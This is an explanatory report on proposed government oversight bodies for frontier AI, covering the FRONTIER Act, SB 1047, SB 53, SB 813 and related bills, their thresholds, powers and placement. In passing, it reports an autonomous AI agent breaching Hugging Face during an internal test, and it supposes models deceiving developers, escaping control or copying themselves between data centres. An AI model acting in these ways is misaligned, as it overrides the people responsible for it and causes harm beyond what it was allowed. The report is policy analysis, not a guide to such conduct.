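# Government oversight bodies for frontier AI: why proposed laws create them, who sits on them, what powers they hold and how they can be captured

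## What an oversight body for frontier AI is, and which laws propose one

An oversight body for frontier AI is a public institution with a legal mandate to supervise the companies that build the most capable AI models. It may be a voting commission, an office inside an existing department, or a separate agency. Between 2023 and December 2026, members of the United States Congress and the California legislature made more than ten proposals to create such a body or give its work to an existing one. None of the federal proposals has become law.

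For now, the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that CAISI examines models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Most of the bills would replace such agreements with legal duties.

### Which models and which companies

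Bills usually define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. The common threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model. Computation is a rough proxy for danger, but a developer can calculate it before training, when the model's abilities can't yet be measured.

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill sorts the developers it covers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the tiers as follows.

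| Tier | Who falls in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register with the government |
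| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed private verifier for continuing assessment |

The two financial tests cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates, and a company must meet both. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion but earned only $3 billion would therefore stay in the middle tier, however capable its models were.

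The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition would not cover a model that slowly degraded public debate or discriminated against a million loan applicants.

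The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let the official in charge raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The official must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which generally let developers reach a given capability with less computation. If a dangerous model one day needs only 10²⁵ operations, the official could not bring its developer under the law, and Congress would have to amend the statute. The European Union's thresholds are lower, CSIS notes, and its regulator can designate a smaller model directly if that model poses a systemic risk.

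Definitions also change between drafts. FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with existing state laws and finds that it left out developers with revenue of $50 million or less, did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and did not count a model's deception of its developer as a safety incident. By July, FRONTIER had reversed all three choices. A young company with a very large model and few customers would have been outside the June draft but falls in FRONTIER's lowest tier.

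Other bills use dollar thresholds to decide which systems they cover. California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, applied to systems that cost more than $100 million to train (Myrow, *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models*, 2024). The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 has two tests: more than $100 million in training computation, at US cloud prices, and at least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous year.

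That second bill may well not cover the incident that preceded it. Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began inside an internal test and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), while the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. FRONTIER would fit this incident better, since it defines a company as a frontier developer from the start of training and its emergency powers extend to internal use.

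### Statutes, rules and lawsuits

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. An agency rule is a binding regulation that an agency writes under authority from a statute, normally after publishing a draft and taking public comments. Enforcement by an attorney general means that the government's chief lawyer sues a company for a penalty or an order to comply.

FRONTIER uses all of these for its safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute lists the subjects a framework must address, from risk thresholds to the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A Commerce Department official then has 180 days to issue rules with minimum requirements. If a developer falls short, the US Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A state attorney general who has opted in to the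 scheme can also sue, but must pause if the federal government brings its own case over the same violations.

How a law divides work between offices matters when judging any body it proposes. An agency that writes rules may have no power to take a company to court, leaving that to an attorney general who may have no staff who understand the models.

### Four forms of body

The mildest form of oversight body is a study commission, a temporary panel that makes recommendations but has no power to regulate companies. The National AI Commission Act, which Lieu and colleagues introduced in June 2023, would have set up a bipartisan panel to advise Congress and the president on how to regulate AI.

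A standing commission or board has several members who decide by vote. The final version of California's SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models in the state government. A state agency would have written the rules on which models the law covered and how auditors should work, and the board would have had to approve them. The state attorney general would have enforced the law.

In a single-headed office, one official makes the decisions. FRONTIER would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The Under Secretary would make the rules, receive incident reports and keep the register of developers. Only the Secretary could issue an emergency order against a model, the bill's strongest power. An earlier Senate bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of December 2024, proposed a similar design, with an Artificial Intelligence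 Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

The last form is what the bills call an independent verification organization (IVO), a private firm or nonprofit that the government licenses or designates to assess developers. SB 813, a California bill from the 2025–26 session, centres on this design. Because an IVO is not a public body, someone in government still has to grant its licence and withdraw it if the IVO does poor work. In FRONTIER, the Under Secretary has this role.

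Real proposals mix these forms. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is part testing programme and part study. The Energy Department would have to start testing advanced systems within 90 days, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that did not comply, according to the bill tracker LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025). The text of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the programme's purpose as supplying Congress with data for later regulation. Within 360 days the department would also owe Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight. That plan could include licensing or a new agency, and even nationalisation is among the options, as MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* points out with approval. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that regards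 superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival.)

### The main proposals

The three leading proposals date from the weeks after the November 2026 elections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's November revision of FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Mark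 Warner proposed a different bill, also called the SAFE AI Act, in July.

Press coverage can obscure a proposal's legal status. Only an introduced bill is formally before a legislature. A discussion draft is full legislative text that its authors circulate for comment, and an outline or framework describes a law that nobody has written yet. The SAFE AI Act went from outline to discussion draft in 13 days. Beyer's office published the draft on 2 December, in a release that Targeted News Service carried, and Schiff announced the MONITOR Act's introduction the next day.

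| Proposal and date | Body | Form | Strongest power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission Act, June 2023 | National AI Commission | Study commission | Recommendations | Introduced bill; lapsed January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California), 2024 | Board of Frontier Models | Board | Approval of state rules | Passed the legislature; Governor Newsom vetoed it, September 2024 |
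| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | AI Safety Review Office, Commerce | Single-headed office | Review of models before release | Introduced bill; lapsed January 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Testing programme, Energy Department | Single-headed department | Compulsory testing, with daily fines | Introduced bill; in Senate committee |
| SB 813 (California), 2025–26 | Private verifiers under state designation | Private verifier | Designation of verifiers | State bill of the 2025–26 session |
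| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | CAISI, with a basis in statute, and IVOs | Office plus private verifiers | Licensing of verifiers | Discussion draft; its sponsors split it into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and IVOs | Single-headed office plus private verifiers | Emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model | Introduced bill; in House committees |
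| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 revision | Regulator in Commerce, and IVOs | Office plus private verifiers | Blocking of dangerous models | Summary out 19 November; no full text by 29 November |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Homeland Security Department | Single-headed department | Orders to slow or shut down a system | Introduced bill; in House committee |
| National AI Charter Act, October 2026 | National AI Charter Authority | Chartering agency, as for national banks | Refusal of a company's right to operate | Framework only |
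| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Regulator in Commerce, and IVOs | Office plus private verifiers | Approval before release | Senate bill, announced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | CAISI, Commerce | Office with its own evaluators | Blocking of release; limits on capability growth | Discussion draft |

Rep. Pramila Jayapal's Charter Act would intervene most in the companies themselves, by requiring AI companies to hold a charter. Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and smaller ones would apply to the new authority. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years. The framework does not define "AI company" (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026), so it is unclear whether a bank or a hospital chain with its own models would need a charter.

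Two other bills fit the table's pattern less closely. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The American AI Security Act, from Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would create no new body and would send models to the National Security Agency for a 30-day review before release. A developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, so a shortage of reviewers would favour the developer.

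### Federal floor or federal ceiling

The sponsors of these bills have been more divided over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, than over the design of the oversight body. A federal "floor" lets states go beyond the federal rule, while a "ceiling" does not. For example, if federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a state could require a report within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling.

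The July text of FRONTIER barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary listed the state laws it targeted, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which regulate frontier developers. Reports conflict on what the June draft would have done to state frontier laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws on how companies build models, and that Trahan's office said the frontier laws of those three states would be "federalized". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override state frontier laws.

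Industry argues for a single national rulebook on grounds of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the association's own assumptions. The estimate is also a poor guide to frontier bills because it covers state AI laws of every kind. States have mostly copied one another's laws on frontier models. CSIS found that the California, New York and Illinois laws impose the same core duties and differ mainly in definitions and scope, so a company that complies with one already meets many of the others' requirements. Opponents of preemption argue that Congress would replace working state laws with a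 weaker national one that states could not improve.

Opponents of federal preemption of state AI laws are winning for now. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trahan's November revision of FRONTIER changed its standards from a maximum that states could not exceed to a minimum that they can. Neither the MONITOR Act nor the SAFE AI Act would override stronger state laws. Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, has said he would reject any bill that prevents states from exceeding federal standards.

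### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before then. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a December floor vote on a package that could include FRONTIER, but Trahan has since reworked that bill and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. That leaves the SAFE AI Act as the only one of the three leading bills with a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah.

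According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the new House members include Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and now wants independently verified safety standards and fines at the federal level. It is unclear who would handle such a bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

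President Trump is the larger obstacle. He has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry and in September signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the main AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). But his administration's AI task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues regard the MONITOR Act's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does.

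A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If every Democrat voted in favour, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win over the four senators, but would struggle to get enough Republican votes to override a veto unless its rules were weakened until they were of little use. He sees better odds for narrower measures such as incident reporting, and for provisions attached to legislation Congress has to pass anyway. Lawmakers are already trying to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

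## Why bills create a standing body

Supporters of a standing body, meaning a permanent one with its own members or staff, argue that regulating frontier developers without one leaves gaps. They say that technical rules in a statute go out of date, that developers know far more about their models than the state does, that someone has to be able to act within days, and that one office should be responsible for duties that would otherwise be scattered. Legislators can still regulate developers without creating a new body. California's SB 53, the first state law on frontier models, relies on existing offices, and the state's legislators have twice proposed a board or commission for AI and ended up without one.

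### Technical rules go out of date

California's SB 1047, for example, covered a new model only if its training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill, explains that the computing threshold could prove too high or too low. Better data and design might one day make a model trained with 10²⁵ operations dangerous. Or models trained with 10²⁶ might prove harmless, and the regulator would waste time on them while far larger ones were in use.

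The bill's threshold for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, had an even weaker basis. A company that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a model would have become responsible for the result. Below that level, the original developer would have stayed responsible. The committee's staff compared two rough figures. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (small chunks of text), according to a leaked specification. OpenAI also reported that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth as much text. A company could therefore have changed how a model behaved while staying far below the threshold.

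Nobody knew the right numbers, so the committee let a new Frontier Model Division reset both computing thresholds by regulation from 2027. If the division did nothing, the original numbers would stay in force. But the committee left the $100 million test in the statute, so the division could not have covered a dangerous model that cost $90 million to train. FRONTIER has a similar weakness because its official can only raise the thresholds. A standing body can keep rules current only if the legislature lets it change them in the direction needed.

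A standing body may also struggle to keep up with the technology. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have required its commission to review its standards every year, but a committee changed this to "regularly" so that the commission would not spend all its time on reviews. An agency can usually write a rule faster than a legislature can pass a law, but public comment may still be slow for a technology that changes every few months.

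### Developers know more than the state

The expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes the group's view that frontier laboratories know the most about their models' capabilities and risks. Some insiders have said that the companies prefer to keep this information to themselves. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

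Outsiders can sometimes catch a problem from a system's outputs alone. In the 1980s an audit found that American Airlines' booking software put the airline's own flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. Anyone with a timetable and a price list could have checked that. Outsiders would find it much harder to work out why an algorithm rejected a college applicant, and an unreleased AI model has no public outputs to check.

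A disclosure law narrows the gap. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But officials still have to understand this information. If a developer reports that its model failed to help testers make a pathogen, officials need to know whether the testers were biologists, how long they tried and whether the model's safeguards were switched on. This is a strong argument for technical staff in government, but they could work for either a new regulator or an existing centre such as CAISI.

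### Acting within days

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The committee's staff reasoned that law enforcement could respond faster than the emergency office. That makes sense if a user is building a weapon and the police can go to an address, but less sense if a model is copying itself between data centres, because a police force cannot judge the report and has no power over the model. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, by suing for a civil penalty.

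SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court to order a full shutdown in cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Courts can issue emergency orders quickly, so speed alone doesn't require a new body. But a new body could provide a team that already knows the model and can tell a judge, or a minister with the power to act, whether the danger is real.

The need for speed favors a single official over a commission, because members who meet every few weeks and decide by vote would struggle to handle an emergency. FRONTIER gives its emergency power to one person, the Secretary of Commerce. SB 813's commission would have had no emergency powers.

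### One responsible office

California divides oversight duties among several offices. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, the Department of Technology recommends changes to definitions, and the attorney general files lawsuits. The Government Operations Agency will register AI auditors. No one is responsible for checking whether a company's incident reports are consistent with its audits.

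The Little Hoover Commission, California's independent oversight agency, argued for a central entity when it supported SB 813, citing its own 2024 report, which recommended an AI Council. But that council would have overseen the state government's use of AI rather than the companies that build it, so the recommendation only weakly supports the kind of oversight body these bills propose.

A sensible division would leave the uses of AI to existing sector regulators and give one office responsibility for the frontier models themselves. Health regulators understand hospitals and banking regulators understand credit, and a new AI office would take years to learn about either. But sector regulators usually encounter a model only when somebody in their sector uses it. When the OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, no bank or hospital was involved whose regulator could have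 stepped in beforehand.

### Licensing agencies and aviation regulators

Many people first heard the idea of an AI regulator from the industry, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new federal agency should license work on models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Licensing suits the problem in that a company has to make its case before it acts, and losing a licence hurts even a company that could pay any fine. It is harder to decide what an applicant should have to prove. A medical board can fail a candidate because doctors broadly agree on what a doctor should know, but there is no such agreement about what makes a frontier model safe. Critics also charge that licensing protects established companies from new competitors.

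Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, instead wants AI regulation modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He argued for this in a June 2026 essay, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes at length. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model did not meet high safety standards, its release should be "blocked or reversed". This is a firmer position than the company took in March 2024. Anthropic also expected testing to become a legal requirement then, but it thought it was not yet obvious which standards would be appropriate and wanted to try out a testing regime first.

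The comparison with the FAA fits the basic problem. Passengers can't inspect an aircraft any more than users can inspect a model, one failure can kill many people, and the FAA can ground a whole fleet when it discovers a flaw. But the FAA certifies aircraft against detailed standards that draw on decades of crash investigations, and AI has no comparable standards. In a letter opposing a bill on AI auditors, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the current auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and noted that it had no standard audit procedures.

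AI differs from aviation in two other ways. An airline can't redesign a certified aircraft without involving the regulator, but anyone can fine-tune a model once its weights are public, and no regulator can withdraw the copies. Aircraft also endanger the public mostly in flight, while the SB 53 analysis warns that the most serious risks from a model may appear well before its release, so an FAA for AI that only examined models on their way to market would miss them. Amodei himself calls the analogy the best one "at least at the current stage". It is a good argument for giving some body the power to test and stop models, but that body would have to develop many of its tests as it went along.

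*Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, the legislators' announcement on EIN Presswire, makes a milder comparison. It likens SB 813 to electrical standards and to LEED, a certification scheme for green buildings. Private organisations write both, so the comparison arguably gives more support to opponents who think the state should leave AI standards to existing private bodies. A voluntary label also does little to constrain a developer that doesn't want one.

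### Courts and voluntary standards

The cheapest alternative to a standing body is enforcement by an attorney general, which is what California has. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 requires large developers to write a safety framework and follow it, but doesn't set a minimum level of safety the framework must achieve. The attorney general can therefore sue a company for breaking its own framework, but has no case if the company follows a weak one.

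Another option is liability, which lets people sue for harm they suffer. It was central to the argument over SB 813 in April 2025, when the bill was very different. Private certifiers, chosen by the attorney general, would have assessed AI models, and certification would have shielded a model's developer from almost all claims for injury or property damage. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's versions and analyses, includes a hypothetical case from the Senate's staff. A company puts certified self-driving software in its cars, notices serious safety problems, and deploys the cars anyway. A car kills a pedestrian, and the family can't sue either the company or the developer. The staff argued that the threat of a lawsuit makes companies keep looking for dangers after passing a test. Consumer Attorneys of California added that courts already decide every day whether a company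 took reasonable care.

They had a point, and legislators first weakened the shield and later removed it. But courts award damages only after the harm, and no company can pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest catastrophes. Courts also need a standard for judging whether a developer took reasonable care. A standing body's standards would help them do that, so liability and a standing body would probably work better together than either would alone.

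Industry groups generally prefer voluntary standards. TechNet, a trade association, urged California to build on the work of organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization, and noted that the state's Air Resources Board and Department of Motor Vehicles already do so. These organisations can draw on thousands of specialists, but the Chamber of Commerce itself says they take many years to reach consensus, so they are open to the same complaint of slowness that is made about statutes. Voluntary standards also have no one to enforce them, and neither does the companies' September accord with President Trump, which TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) describes as "morally binding".

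### How California ended up without a commission

The Board of Frontier Models was a late addition to SB 1047 (2024), meant mainly to check the power of the regulator below it. Earlier versions of the bill had only a Frontier Model Division, inside the Department of Technology. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also made the division responsible for adjusting the computing thresholds and accrediting auditors. Staff pointed out that the division would now decide both which companies the law covered and how strictly to enforce it. The committee therefore put a five-member board above the division, with seats for industry, academia and the open-source community, to keep its work fair and open to the public.

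Newsom vetoed the whole bill that September, objecting to its scope and its evidence. He wrote that SB 1047 singled out the largest models while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, that it could give the public "a false sense of security", and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. None of these objections was about the board. Newsom also wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", which is the main reason people give for having a standing body.

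**SB 53 (2025).** In June 2025, the governor's expert group advised policymakers to make sure they could update their thresholds and, if necessary, replace computing power with another measure. The July edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a bill that did part of this without a board. The attorney general would have received incident reports and could have redefined "large developer" by regulation, with a first update by January 2027 and yearly updates after that.

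By September the attorney general had lost both roles. Incident reports now went to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Department of Technology would send the legislature yearly recommendations on definitions. This time there is a recorded reason for removing the rulemaking power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists its removal among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping mandatory audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce was among those demanding amendments.

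In practice, this delays changes to the law. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. If it recommends a lower computing threshold, the legislature will have to pass a bill and the governor sign it, and the change will normally take effect the following January. A dangerous class of models could stay outside the law for a year even if everyone agreed it was dangerous.

By the summer of 2026, SB 813 no longer included a liability shield. It proposed a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, which the state would have had to set up by July 2027. The commission would have written two sets of standards for auditors to apply, one for compliance with state law and a stricter one for developers that wanted to show they did more than the law required. It would have had no power to block a model or fine a developer.

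The California Chamber of Commerce raised two main objections, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's report for its 1 July hearing. The first was that seven people could not have the expertise to judge standards for healthcare, finance, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. The second was that the bill didn't explain how the commission would adopt its standards, including whether they would go through the state's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice and comment, and whether they would be advice or something closer to binding rules.

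Supporters answered the first objection by explaining how SB 813 would divide the work. The commission would draw on independent experts to write and update the standards, and auditors would do the technical work of applying them. The Alliance for Secure AI also wrote that technical requirements in a statute "risk becoming obsolete before implementation". The committee suggested remedies for both objections. The bill's author could give the commission more staff by building it more fully into its parent agency, or have working groups draft each standard and recommend it to the full commission, which could then adopt it under the Administrative Procedure Act.

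The objection about expertise was strong against SB 813, which covered AI of every kind. It is weaker against a body for frontier models, which would deal with a few companies and a short list of risks. The Chamber had also used this objection before, complaining in 2025 that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to approve private certifiers. The procedural objection was harder to dismiss. Under amendments that the author accepted at the July hearing, a court could treat an audit under the commission's standards as relevant evidence in a lawsuit. Nominally voluntary standards could therefore have acquired legal weight without the public having a chance to comment on them.

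By 24 August the bill no longer included the commission or either set of standards. The version Newsom signed on 9 September, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, has a smaller scope. It requires the Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how private verifiers can qualify for state designation, but doesn't require developers to hire one.

The late-August floor analyses of the bill don't name anyone who asked for the commission's removal or give a reason for it. The signing statement from the bill's author, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney), doesn't mention the commission. The removal has at least three possible explanations.

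The first is money. The Assembly Appropriations Committee expected ongoing costs, probably in the tens of millions of dollars. Some of this would pay for experts to turn the working groups' advice into standards, and for staff to take those standards through the Administrative Procedure Act process. The remedies for the Chamber's objections had therefore helped make the commission expensive.

Opposition is another possible explanation. TechNet, the Chamber and a Los Angeles-area business association registered objections in July. On 30 August, CalMatters listed only one registered opponent, the Business Software Alliance, and Anthropic had joined the supporters.

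The commission may also have looked redundant. The July text would have given its duties to an e-Safety Advisory Commission if a separate bill, AB 1709, created one. Newsom signed AB 1709 on 10 September, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). But redundancy can't be the full explanation, because the final SB 813 doesn't give the duties to that commission either. Cost and opposition both fit the timing, but these documents don't make clear which mattered more.

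### Studying the question first

Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom issued an executive order that moved some of the law's deadlines forward by about a year. The order also convened a new expert group to recommend how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Some people similarly want Congress to study the problem before it designs a regulator.

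*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) makes the fullest case for creating a new body. Zoë Baird, a former adviser to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo who is now at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, thinks Congress is unprepared to legislate. She proposes a bipartisan commission of congressional leaders, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts, which would have six months to produce a first report. It would consider what the federal government should do and which capabilities it lacks, what developers and deployers should be responsible for, how companies and governments should share information, and which international agreements are most urgent, including with China. Baird would require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the companies right away, without waiting for the report.

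Baird's precedents are the commissions that rethought American intelligence after the Cold War and after the September 2001 attacks. The second is a weaker example of speed than she suggests. The six-month blueprint she praises came from a private task force at the Markle Foundation, which she led at the time, and the official 9/11 Commission took another 20 months to incorporate the task force's ideas. Both commissions also dealt with large agencies that already had staff, budgets and legal powers. On AI, the federal government has CAISI, whose parent institute, as she notes, writes consensus standards and is not a regulator.

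California's first expert group is a closer comparison. It reported about nine months after the veto of SB 1047, and SB 53 became law three months later. That was quick, but expert agreement did not protect the recommendations from lobbying. The group had called for outside assessment of developers, and legislators added yearly audits to SB 53 but later removed them. A voluntary version became law only in September 2026, in SB 813.

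A federal study commission would also be starting later than Baird hoped. Since her October article, members of Congress have put forward the three leading bills, each with an answer to her questions about the government's role and developers' duties. A commission might still help the two parties agree on one of those answers. It would be harder to justify if Congress used it as a reason to delay the safety reviews that Baird wants immediately.

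## Where the body sits in government and who can remove its head

Legislators who want a permanent federal body must decide which part of government it belongs to and whether one person or several will run it. Both choices affect how easily a president can direct it. In June 2026 the Supreme Court made presidential control harder for Congress to limit by ruling that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving a reason.

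### One head or several

The classic American regulatory commission has an odd number of members with staggered terms, a limit on how many can come from one party, and a rule that the president can remove a member only for stated causes. In July 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, proposed a commission of this type, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission, to license and regulate the largest online platforms. The president would have appointed its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could have come from the same party.

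The main attraction of this design is continuity. Because terms end in different years, a new president inherits most of the members. But that continuity can be brief. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair on his first day, as the law allowed. The previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as outgoing chairs customarily do, leaving two members from each party. Even if Trump had dismissed nobody, he would have had a majority once the Senate confirmed Khan's replacement.

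The remaining Democrats would still have been useful, because minority commissioners can read an agency's confidential files and dissent in public. On an AI commission, minority members could warn Congress that the majority had ignored a bad test result. If one person ran the office, Congress might have to depend on a leak to find out.

A single head can act faster than a commission and is easier to hold to account. Alexander Hamilton made the same argument for a single president, writing that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Chief Justice John Roberts quoted that line in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court's FTC ruling. If a Commerce official left a dangerous model in use, Congress would know whom to blame, whereas five commissioners could blame one another. But a single head also makes it easier to get a favourable decision, since a developer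 has to persuade only one person and a president has to replace only one.

### Which department

All three leading bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, mostly because CAISI, which tests models for the government, is already part of the department's standards institute. Another Commerce bureau controls exports of advanced chips. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which lapsed in Congress, would have covered frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power in one scheme. A regulator that knows where the chips went can use that information to check what a developer reports about its training runs.

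But Commerce also exists to help American companies sell, and that role has already caused trouble in the chip trade. According to Lau and colleagues, by May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Its agents also spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, influenced his decisions. That allegation is unproven. FRONTIER would let the same Secretary suspend a company's model.

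The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 would put AI oversight in the Energy Department. The department's national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers. They also design the country's nuclear weapons, so their staff can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one. The staff have less experience with commercial software. The department also has reasons to want AI to advance quickly, since it works with leading AI companies on scientific research and has offered federal land for data centres.

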